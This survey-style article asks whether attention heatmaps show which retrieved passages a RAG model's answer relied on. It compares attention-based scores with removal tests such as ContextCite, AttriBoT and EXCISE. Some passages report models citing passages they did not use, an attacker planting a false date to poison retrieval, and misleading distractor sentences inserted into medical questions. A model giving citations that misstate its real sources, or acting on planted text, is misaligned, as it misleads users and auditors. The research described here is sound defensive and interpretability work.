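# Do Attention Weights Show Which Passages a Language Model's Answer Relied On?

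## Retrieved passages, attention weights and what it means to rely on a source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Search engines, customer-support tools and medical question-answering systems use this method. As the model writes, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set the proportions in which it mixes information from earlier text. Developers often draw these weights as a heatmap over the passages and assume that the answer came from the brightest one. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019. They disagree about the weights themselves and about what it means for an answer to "come from" a passage.

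### How a RAG system answers

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every chunk into vectors (lists of numbers) and selected the few chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator, which was a language model with 400 million parameters, then wrote the answer. Much of the method's appeal is that an operator can correct or replace the chunks without retraining anything. But the generator can also use prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can produce without the chunks. When no retrieved chunk contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real user queries. Some of those answers may have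 come from clues in the chunks and the rest from prior knowledge.

That first generator took the passages one at a time. For each passage z it computed the probability of an answer y to the question x, and the system added up the results, weighting each by the probability that the retriever gave to the passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A useful by-product of this design is a number for each passage. Lewis and colleagues tracked that number as the system wrote, using a variant that repeats the sum for every word. When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage that mentions the novel dominated at the word "Sun", and then the shares evened out. The generator had apparently already learned the rest of the title, since a version without retrieval completed it when given only "The Sun".

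Current systems usually compute no such sum. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the common formulation, in which the model receives the question and all the context units together as one long input. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, list this retrieve-then-generate arrangement alongside others, such as systems that retrieve a similar example and edit it. With everything in one input, the model computes no separate probability for each passage, so a number per passage has to come from something else. Attention weights are an obvious candidate because the model already computes them.

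The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the passages, the question and the answer so far. The system picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

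An invented example will recur in later sections. Someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the retriever returns three passages:

- Passage A comes first and has 300 tokens about the bridge's designer.
- Passage B stands in the middle. It has 60 tokens and includes the statement that the bridge opened in 1932.
- Passage C comes last and has 100 tokens about another bridge, which opened in 1941.

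The model answers "1932". For simplicity, treat the year as a single token.

### Layers, heads and the attention formula

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention stage, in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward stage, which transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The best reason to look at attention is that no other part of the design moves information between positions, so information in passage B can reach the answer only through attention.

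Several attention heads work in parallel within each layer. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may draw on. The better the match, the higher the score. The head divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally the head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the products. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

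Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division by √d is meant to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients, which the model learns from, almost vanish.

For a single token at position i, the formula comes to

output_i = α_i1 v_1 + α_i2 v_2 + … + α_ii v_i

where α_ij is the weight on token j and v_j is the value vector of token j. The sum stops at position i because a text generator masks everything later: it sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those into weights of zero.

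Each term of that sum is a weight α_ij multiplied by a value vector v_j. The weight depends on how well a query matches a key. The value vector holds the content that token j passes on, and the head computes it with a separate matrix. A heatmap of attention weights shows the α's but not the v's.

The original transformer had six layers in its decoder, the half that produces the output, and eight heads in each attention stage. The heads in a layer differ in what they match. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. From the second layer on, the vector at a token in passage C can therefore already hold information from passages A and B. Present-day models are much larger. Suppose the one in the bridge example has 32 layers with 32 heads each. When it produces "1932", each of its 1,024 heads has a weight for each of the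 460 passage tokens, which makes 471,040 weights. A heatmap over three passages needs only three numbers, one per passage. The next section explains how developers reduce the weights to those three.

Vaswani and colleagues encouraged people to look at the weights. They wrote that, as a side benefit, "self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and they printed examples in which individual heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. They offered this as an observation about a translation model and did not test whether the weights explain its outputs.

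### Reliance as causal dependence

An answer relies on a passage when it depends on the passage causally, meaning that the answer would have been different or less likely without it. Reliance is therefore a comparison between the model's actual run and one in which the passage is absent, while attention weights describe only the actual run. The weights may predict the result of that comparison well, but the formula used to compute them does not guarantee this.

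Without passage B, the model might still answer "1932" but with lower probability, or it might answer "1941". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two kinds of effect for training documents. One measure is the change in the model's loss (its numerical error on the answer) when a document is left out of training. The other is whether the content of the answer changes. In the paper's example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If it would have written "at least 3,000 kilometers" without some document, that document contributed to the content of the answer. If it would have written "3,475,000 meters", the document did not, because the two answers mean the same. The same distinction applies to passages in the input, so a measured drop in probability should not be treated as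 a change of answer.

An auditor has practical reasons to find out which passage an answer relied on. If the model had answered "1941", the auditor could trace the error to passage C and see that the model had misread a text about another bridge. If an attacker had slipped a false date into the collection, the auditor could find the planted passage. And if the answer relied on no passage, correcting passage B would not correct the answer, which removes one of the main reasons for using retrieval. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied their method to the first two tasks, checking statements and detecting poisoned contexts. They call the general task context attribution, which means scoring each part of the supplied context for its role in producing a given answer.

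### Supporting an answer and causing it

Worledge and colleagues named the two senses of "source". Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement. It compares the statement with the source and does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused a model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to passages in the input.

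A passage can support an answer without having caused it. Passage B supports "1932" whatever happened inside the model. If the bridge is famous and the model learned the year in training, it might have given the same answer, with the same confidence, even if the retriever had never found B. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the text of an answer cannot show whether the model recalled it or copied it, because recalled and copied text can be identical. Their method compares the model's internal states with and without the document, but they stress that even this does not certify the source of any single answer.

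The citations that many RAG systems print do not settle which passages an answer relied on either. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each phrase to another document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document had been picked at random, and 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before. The paper's abstract reports the second figure as the share of citations that lack a causal basis, but it is a rate for planted phrases in one model. The result does show that a matching string of words can be enough to make the model cite a document.

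Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring how often models answer without using their passages. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, while one that repeats the original has relied on its training. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from training. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from training still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

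These percentages depend on the edit. On one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one to 16.3% when it was more than a century away, presumably because a wildly wrong date is easier to reject. The test also creates a conflict that the original question did not contain. A model that follows the edited passage may still have answered from training when the passage and its training agreed, so the low percentages don't prove that it relied on the passages in those cases.

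*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) helps explain how a model can cite a passage it did not use. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped activations between the runs to find which parts of the model make it more likely to open a citation bracket. Much of the effect began with a match between a name in the document and the same name in the question. The model's representation of the answer was not among the parts that mattered most. The evidence comes from one model and short factual questions of a fixed form, but it suggests that citing can happen alongside answering without depending on it.

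Conversely, a passage can cause an answer without supporting it, as happens when the model misreads the passage. If the model in the example had answered "1941", passage C would have caused the answer but not supported it, since C is about another bridge. A corroborative method would find no support in the three passages and return nothing, whereas a contributive method would return C, the passage that someone debugging the system needs to find.

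### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap is an explanation of a model's output, and explanations also have two standards to meet. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the program made the prediction.

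The word "faithful" has other uses in the literature on RAG, which often causes confusion. Igbekele and Daramola use "faithfulness" for how closely an answer follows the retrieved sources. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A citation of passage C for "1941" would fail that test, although it would be correct as a contributive explanation. Below, the word has Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

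In the bridge example, a heatmap that highlights "opened in 1932" in passage B would convince readers because they can see that B contains the answer. They would find it just as convincing if the model had recalled the year from training. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could tell when to distrust the model, but the highlights would have no connection to the model's reasoning.

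They instead treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. Researchers can test that claim, for instance by erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the output changes. In their account, heatmaps can pass such tests on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, but they do not vouch for that assumption. They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask how far one can trust a given method on a given model and task.

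## How attention weights become a score for each passage

The number that a heatmap shows for a passage is its passage attention score. In the bridge example it has to summarise the weights behind a single token, "1932", and for a ten-token answer there would be ten times as many, about 4.7 million. Most ways of reducing them are variations on one formula. For a passage P,

score(P) = 1/(T·L·H) · Σ_t Σ_l Σ_h Σ_{j in P} α(l, h, t, j)

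where α(l, h, t, j) is the weight that head h in layer l puts on input token j while the model produces answer token t, and T, L and H are the numbers of answer tokens, layers and heads. The formula averages over answer tokens, layers and heads, and then adds up the results for the tokens of the passage. Each step has alternatives in common use, and they can put different passages on top.

### Which tokens to read from

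The model predicts "1932" from the vector at the token just before it, so the relevant weights are the ones at that earlier position. An easy off-by-one mistake is to use the weights at "1932" itself, which the model computes one step later to predict what follows the year.

When an answer has more than one token, the score also depends on which tokens' attention is used. Suppose the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932". *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) draws its heatmaps from the first answer token only, which here would be "The". *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) averages over all the tokens in the answer, or in any part the user selects. In a long sentence, the year makes up only a small part of that average, so someone who wants to know where the year came from should select only the year.

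Other methods use the attention that documents receive from the question's tokens instead of the answer's. Re-rankers, which reorder retrieved documents by relevance, often do this. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) introduced a widely copied version in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. They place the question after the documents and assume that its tokens attend more to relevant documents than to irrelevant ones. Tokens in a text generator cannot attend to later tokens, so these weights are fixed before the answer begins and would be the same whether the model answered "1932" or "1941". The score may estimate relevance well, but it cannot show which passage caused a particular answer.

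Even for ranking, the scores depend on which tokens the attention weights are read from. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction about what to look for barely changed the scores when placed before the documents, as is usual. The instruction affected the ranking only when they moved it next to the question and also read the weights from its tokens.

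### Layers and heads

The simplest option is to average over every head in every layer, but this can hide a strong signal from a few heads. If ten of the 1,024 heads in the example each put a weight of 0.5 on the token "1932" in passage B, and the others put nothing there, the average weight on that token is only about 0.005. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry show how much heads can differ, using a question about the length of a field goal in an American football game. One head of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

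Taking the maximum over heads would keep the 0.5, but it would also keep a large weight from any head that attends strongly to something irrelevant. *FunnelRAG* (2024) compared several schemes on two question-answering datasets and got better results from a maximum over heads than from a maximum over layers. It argues that a maximum over heads can pick out an influential head, while a maximum over layers discards clues that other layers captured. Later work selects heads or learns a separate weight for each.

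Some researchers leave layers out. Zhang and colleagues used layers 1 to 26 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting from 0. They excluded layer 0 because they consider it dominated by the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the model), and the end of the stack because it specialises in producing output. Sometimes the model's design restricts the choice. Gemma 3 has some layers with local attention, which covers only nearby text, and others with global attention. Karypis and colleagues used only the global layers. A local layer may be unable to reach a distant passage, so a low weight there is not evidence about the passage's content.

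### Sum or mean over a passage's tokens

Suppose the developer has averaged over all layers and heads at the position that predicts "1932". Each passage token now has one weight, and the passages compare as follows:

| Passage | Tokens | Mean weight per token | Sum of weights | Share by sum | Share by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the designer) | 300 | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 44% | 16% |
| B (opened in 1932) | 60 | 0.0015 | 0.09 | 33% | 60% |
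| C (another bridge) | 100 | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 22% | 24% |

Passage A ranks first by sum and last by mean, even though both columns come from the same run of the same model. A reader who saw only one of the heatmaps could not tell from it that the other ranking existed.

The sum is a sensible measure because it corresponds to the total proportion of the heads' mixtures that came from the passage, but it favours long passages. A comes first because it has five times as many tokens as B, although its tokens receive the least attention on average. The weights from each question token add up to 1, which limits what all the documents receive together, but a long document can still take a larger part of that total, as A does. Chen and colleagues, who use the sum, are therefore wrong to argue that the fixed total avoids this bias. *LBR* (2026) reports the effect in recommender systems built on language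 models, where the total attention to an item tends to rise with the length of its description. Chen and colleagues also subtract the scores that the documents receive when "N/A" replaces the question. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, describe this subtraction as a way to reduce bias from document length, among other things.

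The mean has the opposite weakness, because irrelevant text dilutes it. If the search step had cut the documents into larger chunks, B might have included 240 more tokens about, say, the bridge's paint. If those tokens drew almost no attention and the other weights stayed the same, B's mean would fall from 0.0015 to 0.0003, below A's, even though the sentence with the date would receive as much attention as before. The sum is just as sensitive to how the documents are cut. Splitting A into two equal halves would give each a sum of about 0.06, and B would then rank first.

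A compromise is to average only the largest token weights. *AttnTrace* (2025) averages the top K weights in each text, with K set by the developer, so that the many low weights in a long text don't dilute those of an important phrase. If five tokens in B carry 0.08 of its total weight of 0.09, their mean is 0.016 whether B has 60 tokens or 300. *FunnelRAG* likewise found that schemes using only selected "representative" tokens did much better than schemes using all of them. The drawbacks are that the developer has another setting to choose, and that a passage may score too high if one or two of its tokens attract attention for irrelevant reasons.

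### Normalising among passages or over the whole input

The three sums in the example add up to 0.27. The other 0.73 went to the instructions, the question, the part of the answer already written, and often the first token, which tends to draw much attention while contributing little content. A heatmap of the whole input would show this, but many heatmaps instead divide each passage's score by the total for the passages, which gives the 44%, 33% and 22% in the table. The percentages would be the same if the sums were 0.012, 0.009 and 0.006, with over 97% of the attention elsewhere.

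The order of averaging and converting to shares also matters. Suppose one layer gives A 0.40 and B 0.20, and another gives A 0.01 and B 0.03. Averaging the layers first gives A 0.205 and B 0.115. But if the developer first converts each layer's weights to shares of the total for A and B, B scores higher, 54% to 46%, because the layer that hardly attended to either passage now counts as much as the other.

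The colour scale is also a form of normalisation. In their pictures of single heads, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry divide every weight by that head's largest weight. This makes patterns visible, but it also means that every picture shows at least one token at full brightness, however small its weight.

### How published recipes combine the choices

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, used passage scores as training labels for a retriever. Their model encoded each passage separately and then attended to all of them while writing the answer. They averaged the attention scores before the softmax rather than the weights after it, so the passage scores are not proportions and have no fixed total. With 100 retrieved passages, the model answered 48.2% of questions exactly right. With only the retriever's ten highest-ranked passages,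 it answered 42.9% exactly right, and with the ten that had the highest attention scores, 46.8%. The attention scores had evidently picked out passages that the model needed. Because the test compared sets of ten passages, it does not show that the top-scoring passage produced any particular answer.

Zhang and colleagues instead wanted to map how a model's attention shifted when they told it which documents held the answer. They normalised attention among the documents to ignore changes in the total attention to documents. Their heatmaps average 100 examples. In choosing these, they prioritised cases where the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one and excluded cases where it turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the maps show what happens when the hint works or at least does no harm.

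| Recipe | Reads from | Layers and heads | Tokens of a passage | Normalisation among passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izacard and Grave | First answer token | Mean over all | Mean, before the softmax | Softmax, for training |
| Chen and colleagues | Mean over question tokens | Sum over all | Sum, after subtracting "N/A" scores | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | First answer token | Mean over heads and layers 1–26 | Mean | Shares within each layer |
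| Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) | Mean over answer tokens | One learned weight per head | Sum | None |

No two of the four make the same choices, so "the attention to passage B" has no meaning until the developer states the recipe.

### ReAttn's corrections for shared words and concentrated weights

Some researchers adjust the weights before adding them up. In *ReAttn*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) do this to correct two problems they see in the method of Chen and colleagues: documents that merely repeat words from the question score too high, and a few tokens in a few documents receive most of the attention, which makes the other documents hard to tell apart.

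For the first fault they borrow inverse document frequency, an old idea in search by which a word counts for less the more documents contain it. They multiply the score of each document token that also occurs in the question by

w = log((N + 1) / (df + 1)) / log(N + 1)

where N is the number of candidate documents and df is the number that contain the token. Tokens that do not occur in the question keep their full score. In the bridge example N is 3. The word "bridge" is in the question and in all three passages, so its factor is 0. The year "1932" is not in the question and loses nothing. But suppose that the bridge's name is in the question and in passages A and B. Its factor is 0.21, although the name is exactly what separates B from C. The formula suits long candidate lists better. Tian and colleagues ranked 200 documents at a time, and a name that occurs in two of 200 keeps 79% of its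 score.

The second correction uses entropy to measure how evenly each document's score is spread over its tokens, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (perfectly even). It multiplies the document's score by 1 plus the difference between the document's entropy and the average entropy of all documents, with high-scoring documents counting for more in the average. Finally, the method normalises the scores to add up to 1.

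This correction makes sense for ranking, because a document that is relevant throughout is often a better result than one with a single matching phrase. It can do harm when the goal is to find the source of a short answer. Suppose again that five tokens of B carry 0.08 of its 0.09, and that the weights in A and C are perfectly even. B's entropy is then 0.54, against an average of 0.85. The correction, applied on its own to the sums in the example, raises A to 0.138 and C to 0.069 and lowers B to 0.063. B drops to last place because the attention to it was concentrated on the date.

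The measured gains are small. Across eleven search datasets, the paper reports that the average nDCG@10 rose from 46.5 to 47.3 with Llama-3.2-3B and from 48.5 to 49.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. This score goes up to 100 and rewards ranking relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The paper's individual scores put the two improved averages slightly lower, at 47.1 and 48.9. With the smaller model, either correction alone raised the average to 46.8. On one collection of scientific papers, the correction for shared words slightly lowered the score when used alone. Tian and colleagues suggest this may be because it penalises technical terms that are common but informative. These tests all measure relevance to a question, not whether an answer relied on the documents that ranked first.

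### Who can obtain the weights

All of these methods need the attention weights, which standard software often does not keep. For an input of 20,000 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads would have to store a 20,000 by 20,000 table of weights for each head, or about 410 billion numbers. FlashAttention and similar implementations save memory by never storing the full table. Zhang and colleagues therefore switched to the slower "eager" implementation, which returns the weights. They ran it only for the answer token they wanted to examine and reused the keys and values the model had already computed for the rest of the input.

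Another solution is to recompute the weights afterwards. The developer saves the token vectors at each layer and repeats the query, key and softmax steps only for the answer's positions. One position and 20,000 input tokens produce about 20 million weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that their whole method, including the recomputation, took less than half as long as a single run of Llama-3.1-8B over the text. The computation needed to obtain the weights is therefore no obstacle for anyone who runs the model themselves.

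Customers of a closed model usually cannot compute these scores, because commercial interfaces generally return text without attention weights. Chen and colleagues, Tran and colleagues and Tian and colleagues all used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their methods need the attention weights from every layer and head. Chen and colleagues note that vendors of proprietary models could implement the method. Depending on the vendor and the model, a commercial interface may also return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote). These cannot produce an attention heatmap, but they are useful for measuring what happens when a passage is removed. A customer could also run an open model on the same passages and draw its heatmap, but that would show the open model's attention, not that of the model that wrote the answer.

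## How removing passages measures reliance

Anyone who can obtain the probability of an answer can measure its reliance on a passage directly, by removing the passage, running the model again and comparing the two probabilities. This method doesn't need attention weights, but it requires deciding what "removing" means, and it can take many runs.

### The leave-one-passage-out effect

Let C be the passages, Q the question and R the answer that the model originally gave. The leave-one-passage-out effect of a passage P is

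effect(P) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without P)

where log is the natural logarithm. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply the same formula to passages, paragraphs or sentences and call the result the leave-one-out error.

R is the same in both terms. In the second run, the model gives a probability to each token of the original answer instead of writing a new one. This takes a single pass through the network and involves no random sampling. It doesn't show whether the content of the answer would change, which requires letting the model write again without the passage.

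In the bridge example, the model answered "1932" with a probability of 0.80. Suppose that removing each passage in turn gives these results:

| Passages in the input | Probability of "1932" | Effect of the missing passage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 | |
| B and C | 0.78 | A: 0.03 |
| A and C | 0.05 | B: 2.77 |
| A and B | 0.82 | C: −0.02 |

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so an effect of 2.77 means the answer was 16 times as likely with B as without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability by a factor of at least two, or an effect of at least about 0.69 in either direction. Only B meets that threshold. Removing A hardly changes the answer's probability, although A ranked first when the developer summed the attention weights.

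Because the effect is a ratio, it doesn't show how likely the answer was to begin with. A fall from 0.0016 to 0.0001 also gives 2.77, even though the model would almost never produce that answer with or without the passage. The probabilities are therefore worth reporting alongside the effects.

The value for C is negative because removing C made "1932" slightly more likely. C contains a competing date, 1941, so removing it left less support for a different answer. A large negative effect would mean that the model gave its answer in spite of the passage, but an effect of −0.02 is too small to conclude much from.

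The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the effect combines the changes in every token. As with attention scores, the user can restrict the measurement to one part of the answer, such as the year. In that case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of only the selected tokens, given the passages, the question and everything the model wrote before them.

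### Deleting, replacing or masking a passage

The simplest way to remove a passage is to delete its tokens and join up the rest, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. But deleting passage A moves B 300 tokens closer to the start of the input, and the model may treat B differently there. Deleting single sentences can also make the remaining ones unclear, for example by leaving "it opened in 1932" without the sentence that identifies "it". In a dataset of short titled documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title as long as any of its sentences remained, which at least preserves the topic.

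Replacing the passage with filler of the same length keeps the other passages where they were. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a placeholder as an alternative but did not use one. But the model may also react to the filler. A note that a passage is missing could make the model more cautious, and an unrelated passage could introduce other dates. The result then measures the difference between B and that particular filler, so anyone who uses this method should try more than one filler.

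A third method, attention knockout, leaves the passage in place but stops later tokens from attending to it, using the same minus-infinity masking that stops earlier tokens from attending to later ones. The mask has to cover all later tokens, not just the answer, because the date in B could otherwise reach the answer through a token in passage C. If the mask applies in every layer and head, nothing from B can reach the rest of the text. The result should match deleting B, except that the position numbers still have a gap where B was.

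*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested attention knockout on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The researchers added to each question one irrelevant sentence that hints at a wrong option. For example, a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led a model to choose "teardrop cells" instead of the correct "smudge cells". A language model wrote candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one that most misled it. Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions and found none in which the extra sentence changed the correct answer.

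Averaged over four models, accuracy was about 65% on the original questions and 40.8% with the distracting sentence. Blocking attention to that sentence in every layer and head restored accuracy to 64.4%. Hong and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which an added sentence hinting at the correct option raised accuracy to 78.5% and blocking it lowered accuracy to 65.0%. Both results are close to the original accuracy, as they should be if the block removes the sentence's influence and does nothing else.

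In a cruder intervention, Hong and colleagues switched off a fixed set of attention heads, chosen to make the models resist distraction. Accuracy rose to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option but fell to 32.9% in the reverse test, when it pointed to the correct one. The models were avoiding whichever option the sentence pointed to, rather than ignoring the sentence.

In those tests the researchers knew which sentence to block, but their full method, EXCISE, has to find it. EXCISE blocks each sentence in turn, measures how much this reduces the model's preference for its first choice over its second, and selects the sentence with the largest effect. Among questions that the model got wrong only after the distractor was added, EXCISE ranked the distractor first 90% to 91% of the time. On an older set of distracting sentences, the figure was 72% to 89%.

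The most influential sentence is often a genuine clinical finding, so a large effect doesn't justify discarding it. When Hong and colleagues blocked the top-ranked sentence in every question, accuracy on the original questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points. EXCISE therefore blocks the top-ranked sentence only if the model's internal representation of it fits poorly with that of the rest of the case. With this check, three models' accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points on the questions with distractors and fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the original ones.

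Hong and colleagues compared blocking with deletion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no clear difference in accuracy. But the added sentences were only about 16 to 20 words long. Deleting a 300-token passage would shift the remaining text much further, so the choice of method could matter more. Blocking also requires control over the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have, though they can delete a passage before sending the input.

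### ContextCite's surrogate model

With three passages, measuring the leave-one-passage-out effects takes only four runs, one with all the passages and three that each leave one out. Measuring the effect of each sentence in the same way takes many more runs, because each sentence needs its own. In the English part of TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, the articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

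Their method, ContextCite, reduces the number of runs by removing many sentences at a time. It fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how likely the answer is when only some of the sentences are present. For a context of d sentences, ContextCite works as follows.

1. Draw n random subsets of the sentences, with each sentence as likely to stay as to go. Record each subset as a list v of d ones and zeros, where 1 means that the sentence stays.
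2. For each subset, delete the other sentences and compute f(v), the probability of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to the logit scale, g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ).
4. Fit a linear formula, g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, using a regression method called LASSO.
5. Read each coefficient w_j as the score of sentence j.

ContextCite converts probabilities to logits because a sum of coefficients can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The conversion also means that ContextCite scores and leave-one-out effects are in different units. In the bridge example, removing B lowers the logit by 4.33, from 1.39 to −2.94, but lowers the log probability by 2.77.

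LASSO chooses the constant b and the coefficients w to minimise

1/(2n) · Σ_i ( g(v_i) − b − Σ_j w_j v_ij )² + λ · Σ_j |w_j|

The first part measures how badly the formula fits the n results. The second is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Without the penalty, a long text would have too many coefficients for the results to determine. In the paper's example, an article about the weather in Antarctica has 98 sentences but only 32 random subsets are used, and a formula with 99 unknowns can match 32 results in infinitely many ways. LASSO's penalty favors solutions in which few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption that few do on news summaries and on Natural Questions. They removed sentences one at a time and found that only a few were relevant to a typical statement, even in long contexts.

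In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The measured logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear formula suits that pattern better than others, such as cases where two passages repeat the same fact.

ContextCite's coefficients also measure something slightly different from leave-one-out effects. A leave-one-out effect compares the full context with the context minus one sentence. A ContextCite coefficient describes how much a sentence adds on average when about half of the other sentences are missing. The two methods agree if the sentences contribute independently on the logit scale. Otherwise, they can rank the sentences differently even when both are correct.

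### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Liu and colleagues looked for faster ways to compute the leave-one-out effect itself. Their first method is exact apart from rounding. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so removing a passage doesn't change the keys and values before it, and the model can reuse them. In the bridge example, the three shortened inputs contain 920 passage tokens in all, but the model has to process only 260 of them: the 160 tokens of B and C when A is missing, the 100 of C when B is missing, and none when C is missing. The saving is this large because the longest passage comes first. With many passages of equal length, it approaches half of the computation. In practice, they measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

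The second method removes each paragraph in turn, keeps only the paragraphs whose removal had the largest effects, and then removes each remaining sentence in turn. For a text with ten paragraphs of five sentences each, removing every sentence in turn takes 50 runs over 49 sentences. Narrowing the text to two paragraphs first takes ten runs over 45 sentences and then ten over nine, which cuts the total number of sentences processed by a factor of about 4.5. The method relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The first stage could still discard a paragraph whose sentences have opposing effects that cancel out.

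The third method uses a smaller model as a proxy. The proxy computes the probability of the large model's answer with and without each sentence of the passages, rather than writing its own answer. On HotpotQA, the effects measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those measured with the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Proxies from a different model family worked somewhat less well. A compromise is to have the proxy shortlist sentences and the large model score only those. When the 8-billion-parameter model shortlisted ten sentences, the list included 85% of those with exceptionally large effects on the large model.

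Combining these methods made the computation more than 300 times faster, so finding the sources of an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. The combined scores were still closer to the exact effects than those of the other methods that Liu and colleagues tried with the Llama models. But even with a correlation of 0.94 over many sentences, the scores for individual sentences can be wrong, and the proxy's scores measure its own reliance, which can differ from the large model's. For example, the large model may have learned a bridge's opening date in training when the small one did not. Removing B would then hurt the small model's prediction far more, and the proxy would overstate how much the large model relied on B. An audit of one disputed answer is safer if the final scores are computed with the model that wrote it.

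### Comparing whole output distributions

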